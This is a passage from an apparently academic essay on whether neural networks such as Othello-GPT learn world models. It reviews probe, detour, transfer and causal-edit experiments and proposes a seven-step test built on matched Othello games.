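We might expect a network with the structure of a map to cope with detours. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with routes through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training example gave a starting intersection, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". Some transformers were trained on shortest routes and others on random walks.

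A linear probe on the last layer could identify which of 4,580 intersections the route had reached. A probe on an untrained network was right 10% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks' predictions were consistent with the map. Their compression test checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Their distinction test checks whether it allows different continuations after routes that differ in intersection or destination. They also replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones and checked whether it still reached its destination.

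| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression score (out of 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score, recall (out of 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance at each turn | 8% | 100% |

The routes in the shortest-route data averaged about 40 symbols, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect only about a third of them. Since the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, the network seems to have failed after most detours. Its training data contained no routes that continued after a wrong turn. The failures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the network was using a map, even though a probe could recover its position on one.

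The network trained on random walks did much better. It still produced some impossible directions, and when the researchers tried to draw the street map that its routes implied, they had to add streets that crossed over others or ran in the wrong direction. A true map with the same rate of random errors looked far more like Manhattan. But the random-walk network handled detours almost perfectly until they became very frequent. It was larger and was trained on about 30 times as many routes, so the type of route may not explain the whole difference.

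The compression score is a harsh measure. A pair of routes scores zero if the network accepts even one continuation after the first route and rejects it after the second. A turn counts as accepted if its probability exceeds 1%, so a turn with a probability of 1.1% after the first route and 0.9% after the second can be enough for a zero. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises reliance on such thresholds. The detours are better evidence because judging whether a route reaches its destination doesn't require a probability threshold.

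Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to the two original versions of Othello-GPT. The championship version did badly on compression and distinction and failed immediately when they introduced detours. The synthetic version did well on both measures, and its games remained nearly perfect with detours. The study therefore supports the realist about the synthetic version, which is the network at the centre of the dispute. But it also shows that we can't tell from a good probe score alone which networks will behave as if they had a map.

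### From orbits to forces

Researchers can also give a trained network a new task that depends on the same world state. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet.

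Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The network predicted the forces poorly. An automatic search for a formula that fitted its predictions gave a different result for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

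This comparison isn't quite fair, because the force on a planet depends on its mass, and positions alone may not reveal the mass of a light planet, which has almost no effect on its orbit. The Sun's slight movement could reveal it, but the researchers rounded positions to steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which is more than the whole range of movement that Jupiter causes in the real Sun. Missing masses don't fully explain the network's errors, though. In the test on our own solar system, the network was given some of the true forces and could have worked out the scale for each planet. A network that used Newton's law should then have got the directions right.

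Kepler could predict orbits from ellipses without knowing about forces, and the network may have learned something closer to his geometry. The experiment therefore undermines the idea that accurate predictions show that a network has learned the deepest theory of its subject. A structural realist can accept this if they claim only that the network has whatever structure a probe has found in it.

### A coarser state than the board

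The Othello experiment in the same study is more troubling for the realist. Vafa and colleagues randomly labelled every board 0 or 1 and trained five kinds of network on small sets of labelled games. If a network generalises by board, it should give the same answer for two move lists that lead to the same board, and its answers for different boards should vary independently. Two scores measure this, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative guess.

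After prior training on Othello moves, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, almost the same as the 0.71 for a transformer that started from random weights. Prior training lowered the score for telling different boards apart in all five kinds of network, and in the transformer it fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The networks were especially likely to confuse boards that permit the same next moves, which suggests that they generalise from the set of legal moves, a coarser state than the board. A network trained to output the board itself often got discs wrong but kept the legal moves right.

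These models may have been weaker than the original Othello-GPT. The paper reports in one place that their top predictions were legal about 90% of the time, and in another that they were nearly always legal. The result still needs explaining, because linear probes can decode the full board from Othello-GPT.

A simple case shows how both results can be true. Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is 10 or −10, depending on which moves are legal. The second is 1 or −1, depending on a disc that doesn't currently affect any legal move. The new task is to report the second number, and the learner gets two examples:

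- (10, 1), with the answer 1
- (−10, −1), with the answer −1

Either number would explain both answers. A learner that starts with weights of zero and adjusts them gradually changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input. It therefore relies mostly on the larger number, with final weights of about 0.099 and 0.0099. For a new activation, (10, −1), it gives 0.98, although the right answer is −1. It has treated two boards with the same legal moves as the same board. If a probe is trained on thousands of positions, including many cases like (10, −1), it learns to ignore the first number and gets every case right.

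Layers may also differ in what they represent. Shai and colleagues found that distinctions that don't affect the next symbol can disappear before the final layer. A probe in the middle of the network could then find the whole board, while a new task that starts from the final layer would mainly have access to the legal moves. Training on a new task can also change the earlier layers, so the results don't depend only on what those layers contained beforehand.

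A probe shows what someone can extract from the activations with plenty of labelled data, and transfer shows what the network generalises from when data are scarce. Structural realism is still tenable, because the two structures are compatible. Any network that has the full board also has the coarser grouping by legal moves. But the realist can't claim that the board is the structure the network most readily uses. The problem is harder for a content realist, because if the network's task is to predict legal moves and its states generalise by legal moves, one could argue that its states represent legal moves and that the board is only a means of computing them.

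### How many explanations fit one network?

The stability argument assumes that artefacts will usually fail when we change the method. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found that thousands of explanations of a very small network passed the same tests. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and had to output 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs was 1.

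The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that gave the right answers with everything else removed, and found 85. They then tried to assign each neuron in a circuit a logical operation, such as "A or B", that was consistent with its activity. This produced 45,543 interpretations, over 500 per circuit on average. In a separate search, they took two algorithms for the task and looked for neurons that could carry the intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to neurons that passed every interchange intervention.

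Some of these explanations conflict. One algorithm computes "A or B" and "A and B", then checks that the first is true and the second false. Its intermediate results are the same whether only A is 1 or only B is 1. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either is true. Its intermediate results distinguish those two cases but are the same when both inputs are 0 and when both are 1. The two explanations therefore differ in which inputs they imply the network treats alike halfway through.

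Sutter and colleagues needed unlimited maps to produce this ambiguity, but here dividing a neuron's activity into ranges was enough. If a neuron's activity equals the number of inputs that are 1, a threshold of ½ makes it an "or" neuron and a threshold of 1½ makes it an "and" neuron. So a realist who allows only simple maps still isn't guaranteed a unique answer.

The conflict is smaller than the totals suggest, though, partly because Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. If a network computes "A or B" twice, both locations are correct, and a realist can accept both. The task also has only four distinct inputs, which even simple maps can sort in many ways, whereas a linear probe for Othello has to classify tens of thousands of positions correctly.

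A realist might commit only to what all the successful explanations share, as structural realists do when two formulations of mechanics make the same predictions. In this network, the shared part may be no more than the table of inputs and outputs, so the realist would be claiming nothing beyond the network's behaviour. The realist has better prospects with Othello-GPT, because "mine" and "yours" can be read from its activations, and editing them changes its predictions, whichever algorithm computes them. Méloux and colleagues' result casts much more doubt on the claim that researchers have found the network's one true algorithm than on the claim that its activations distinguish these states.

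The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. But when one network was trained to compute several logical operations at once, the number of interpretations for each operation fell, at least up to four operations. This gives some support to the stability argument, since a network that must use the same few neurons for several tasks allows fewer rival accounts of what those neurons do.

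## How a combined test would decide between the views

Each experiment so far tests one part of the dispute. Running the tests in a fixed order on a single network, with a specified alternative to the board, would be more informative. No published study seems to do this. The closest is a checklist by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg for deciding whether a world model is learned, emergent and causal. It fixes the allowed functions in advance but includes no new experiments. The procedure below combines their checklist with tests that other researchers have published separately.

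### The seven steps

1. Write the claim as a Ramsey sentence, which for Othello-GPT asserts that some board variable, update rule and read-out fit the network and have the structure of Othello.
2. Decide which terms keep their names. Moves, outputs, activations and the effects of edits can all stay. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also keeps two "bridge principles", one that assigns each move symbol to a square and one that turns a list of moves into a board.
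3. Fix the allowed relations before looking at any results. For example, we might allow weighted sums of the activations after layer 5, the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and edits that add a single vector. Researchers adopted these labels after "black" and "white" had failed on the same network, so a fair test needs a newly trained one.
4. Check whether an untrained network, or a board with scrambled adjacency, satisfies the sentence equally well.
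5. Write the same kind of sentence for a rival structure and find cases where the two disagree.
6. Test predictions that played no part in fitting the probes.
7. List the relabellings that would leave every result unchanged.

The scrambled board in step 4 shows that probe accuracy alone can't distinguish a board from 64 squares in any other arrangement. If we exchange the names of d3 and a1, each of the 64 probes is exactly as accurate as before, because no probe uses the location of its square. The arrangement matters only when we add Othello's rule about lines. On the scrambled board, the diagonal from f5 through e4 ends at a1 instead of d3, so an edit to a1 should affect whether f5 is legal. If the scrambled lines predicted the effects of edits as well as the real ones, we would have no reason to say that the network has the structure of a board.

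In step 7, keeping the names of the move symbols rules out the half turn and the two reflections. It does not settle the names of the colours, because the lists of legal moves would be the same if White moved first and every disc had the opposite colour. We could also distort the activations reversibly and correct the probe to match, as before.

### Two boards with the same legal moves

According to Singh and colleagues, earlier work showed that Othello-GPT first updates its model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. In step 5, the rival to this board model is a coarser state that Vafa and colleagues proposed, the set of legal next moves.

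The rival hypothesis's Ramsey sentence is true of a network if it has a variable and a read-out with the structure of the sets of legal moves. Any network that plays correctly satisfies this, because we can let the variable be whatever the remaining layers predict. A network with the full board also satisfies it, since the board determines the legal moves. The rival hypothesis conflicts with the full-board hypothesis only if we add "and nothing more" to it. It then means that no allowed relation can distinguish the activations for two positions with the same legal moves.

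The simplest such pair comes after a single move. Whether Black opens with d3 or c4, White can reply on c3, c5 or e3. But the two boards have different occupied squares, which a decoder could read from the moves without working out any flips. The following pair, constructed for this comparison, avoids the problem because both games contain the same moves by the same players, but Black plays d3 and c4 in a different order.

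| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | d3 e3 f4 c3 c4 c5 e6 f7 d2 | c4 e3 f4 c3 d3 c5 e6 f7 d2 |
| White discs | c3, c4, c5, d3, d4, d5, e6, f7 | c3, c4, c5, d4, d5, e6, f7 |
| Black discs | d2, e3, e4, e5, f4 | d2, d3, e3, e4, e5, f4 |
| White's legal moves | d1, e1, e2, f2, f3, f5, f6, g4 | d1, e1, e2, f2, f3, f5, f6, g4 |

The boards differ only at d3. In Game 1, White's move to c3 traps the black disc on d3 and turns it white. In Game 2, d3 is still empty at that point, and no later move flips the disc that Black puts there. A decoder given only who played on which squares can't distinguish the games. Vafa and colleagues took a similar precaution by using 210 ten-move openings that were all reorderings of the same moves.

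Li and colleagues' network uses the opposite arrangement of central discs, so we would reflect these games before giving them to it, swapping column a with h, b with g, c with f and d with e.

### What each hypothesis predicts

White is to move, so the disc on d3 is "mine" in Game 1 and "yours" in Game 2.

| Test | Full board | Legal moves and nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for legal moves | The same eight moves in both games | The same eight moves in both games |
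| Linear probe for d3 | "Mine" in Game 1, "yours" in Game 2 | No better than guessing |
| Change e5 to white | f5 stays legal in Game 1 only | The same effect in both games |
| White plays f6, without any edit | Black can play c2 in Game 1 only, b5 in Game 2 only | The same, but only if the network goes back to the earlier moves |
| In Game 1, change d3 to black, then White plays f6 | b5 replaces c2, if the network reuses the edited activation | c2 stays legal and b5 does not become legal |

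The edit to e5 is the most useful test because it doesn't depend on any later move. Before the edit, f5 is legal in both games because it traps e5 against d5. In Game 1, it also traps e4 against d3. Turning e5 white removes the trap against d5, so f5 should remain legal only in Game 1. The edit should also make f6 illegal and g3 legal in both games, so the researcher can use those moves to check that it worked. If the activations contained only the legal moves, the same edit would have to affect both games in the same way. The researcher would have to stop later layers from retrieving the colour of d3 from the activations for earlier moves, because otherwise a difference between the games wouldn't show where the information was.

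Without the edit, the network's play doesn't decide between the views. The two games have the same legal moves, and White replies f6 in both, but Black's options then differ. No update rule can therefore calculate the next set of legal moves from only the current set and the latest move. A device that stored nothing else would fail, but Othello-GPT receives the whole list of moves at every turn and can work out d3 again from that list. For the same reason, getting two moves in a row right, as in Yuan and Søgaard's test, wouldn't show that the network had kept the board from one move to the next.

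Two games with different boards can also have the same legal moves for longer. If Black opens with d3 in one game and c4 in another, and both continue e3, f4, g3, the legal moves are the same after each of the first three moves. They first differ after the fourth, when Black can play f3 in the first game but not in the second.

A third hypothesis, between these two, is that the network tracks which lines make each move legal but not the rest of the board, as the neurons tied to particular lines suggest. Games 1 and 2 can't rule this out, because d3 belongs to such a line in Game 1. The one-move pair can help because the same three lines make White's replies legal after d3 and after c4, and all three end at e5. If the network represents the whole board, turning e4 white should make c2 and c4 legal after d3, but b4 legal after c4. A network that tracked only the lines would respond the same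 way in both games. One that also tracked which squares are occupied might still respond differently, so the two pairs need to be used together.

### What the published experiments suggest

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear probes accurately separate legal from illegal moves in Othello-GPT's activations after layer 5, which they chose for its high accuracy. The probes also distinguished illegal moves that were to occupied squares, trapped no discs, or would have been legal for the other player. So linear probes can recover both the board and the legal moves from the same layer, and finding either one doesn't rule out the other hypothesis. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

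Measuring the distance between activations at successive moves requires no labels. A score for whether a move was illegal, computed from these distances alone, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that some of the structure can be detected without a fitted probe, although the scores for legal and illegal moves overlapped substantially.

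A more direct test uses squares like d3, whose state makes no difference to the current legal moves. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained a network on random Othello games and compared linear probes for these squares with probes for squares that do matter. The probes recovered the irrelevant squares better than chance but less well than the relevant ones, and the gap grew in deeper layers. This counts against the view that the network represents nothing more than the squares that affect the current legal moves, and also against the view that it represents every square equally well.

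Rofin and colleagues also explain why training produces information that the next prediction doesn't need. A network of this type can use the activation for one move when it predicts later moves, so errors in those later predictions also shape the activation. It also applies the same weights at every point in a game, so a calculation useful in one position carries over to others. The researchers retrained the network, split each training step into three parts, and estimated how much each part moved the activations towards their final values along the probes' directions. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

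| Source of the training signal | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next move from this activation | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Predicting later moves that draw on it | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Weights shared with other points in the game | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The first source has no clear effect for the irrelevant squares, but the other two do. The second is a reason to expect that editing d3 might change Black's options after f6, though Rofin and colleagues didn't edit the Othello network.

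The evidence from new tasks is mixed. When Vafa and colleagues gave their networks small sets of randomly labelled boards, the pre-trained transformer scored 0.46 for telling apart different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. But another of their experiments favours the view that the transformer represents the full board rather than just the legal moves. They trained transformers to say which colour had more discs, which the legal moves don't generally determine. The transformer that had already learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. When the task was to say whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Training on the new task might have taught the networks to calculate discs that they hadn't tracked before, but the prior training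 clearly helped.

These results make it unlikely that the activations as a whole encode only the legal moves. They fit a network that represents most of the board, with the parts that matter for the next move represented more clearly. Earlier edits to single discs are consistent with this but don't settle it, because nobody has reported comparing the same edit on matched boards like Games 1 and 2.

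### Predictions of the four views

"Description only" here means the stronger version of that view, which holds that the structure exists only in the researcher's summary. A dash means the view makes no prediction.

| Test | Description only | Deflationary | Structural realist | Content realist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any map allowed, board against lookup table | — | Both fit | — | — |
| Linear maps, trained against untrained network | — | — | The trained network fits much better | The trained network fits much better |
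| Another decoder, equally simple and accurate | Can give an incompatible arrangement | — | Gives the same arrangement | — |
| Linear probe for d3 in Games 1 and 2 | — | — | Finds the difference | Finds the difference |
| Edit to e5 in Games 1 and 2 | — | — | — | f5 depends on d3 |
| Match with the board against match with the legal moves | — | — | — | The match with the board better explains success |
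| Would count against the view | All good decoders agree, even on new networks | A structural claim correctly predicts edits that behaviour and earlier results did not | No good probe finds d3, or good decoders disagree | Edits to the board don't matter, or the match with the legal moves explains success equally well |

The structural realist makes no prediction about edits because a network could have a structure that its later layers ignore. The content realist in the table thinks that content depends on the network using a match between its states and the board. Someone who thinks that a state has content if it carries information and has the right function could reject some of these predictions.

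The first two columns contain mostly dashes, which makes those views hard to refute. Someone who holds the description view can accept a successful probe for d3 as one more fact about weighted sums. But if the structural realist correctly predicts in advance that f5 will stay legal in one game and not the other, the claim about structure has been of some use. The deflationist could reply that the prediction came from the named probe and Othello's rules, and that the word "structure" added nothing. The dispute would then be about what to call the successful theory, since both sides would expect the same results from the next experiment.

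### Limits of the procedure

No experiment can determine which relations to allow. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think that different ways of dividing a network into parts serve different purposes, such as controlling outputs or understanding how the network generalises, and that none is the one true division. On that view, both the board and the legal moves could be good descriptions of Othello-GPT. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are closer to the realist view. They argue that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is well defined. The procedure is compatible with both positions, because it requires researchers to choose the relations openly and early, but doesn't require their choice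 to be uniquely correct.

Passing every test would still leave open what the representation is about. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in the space of activations, from its content, the condition that the vehicle stands for. Steps 1 to 7 could identify a direction that tracks d3 and show that the network uses it. Someone could still say that the direction is about which lists of moves can follow, since the network never encounters a disc. Varying how well the direction matches the board separately from how well it matches the legal moves, as Williams proposes for geography and text, would show which match the network's success depends on. To count a mismatch with d3 as an error, we would also need a theory of what the network, given its training, is supposed to track.

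The answer could also vary within a game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "local" if it works for only some states of the world. Othello-GPT might rely on the board in the middle of the game and on simpler rules near the end, when its correct predictions sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the full board. An average over all positions would hide this, so the matched games should come from every stage.

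A network may fail a test only because the probe was poor, as happened with the linear probes of 2022. A harder case comes from *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, which describes networks that play chess against opponents that make only legal moves but try to provoke an illegal reply. One opponent chose whichever move most increased the error of a linear board probe. If the network relied on the board that the probe decoded, this opponent should have done well. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, it provoked an illegal move in 54% of games, while an opponent that moved at random did so in 67%, and one that chose moves to make an illegal reply as likely as possible did so in 97%. The study concludes that the decoded boards played no causal role in most of its networks. However, the probes read only the last layer, where a network may have already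 turned the board into predictions. We would need to repeat the test with probes on earlier layers before concluding that these networks don't use a board.
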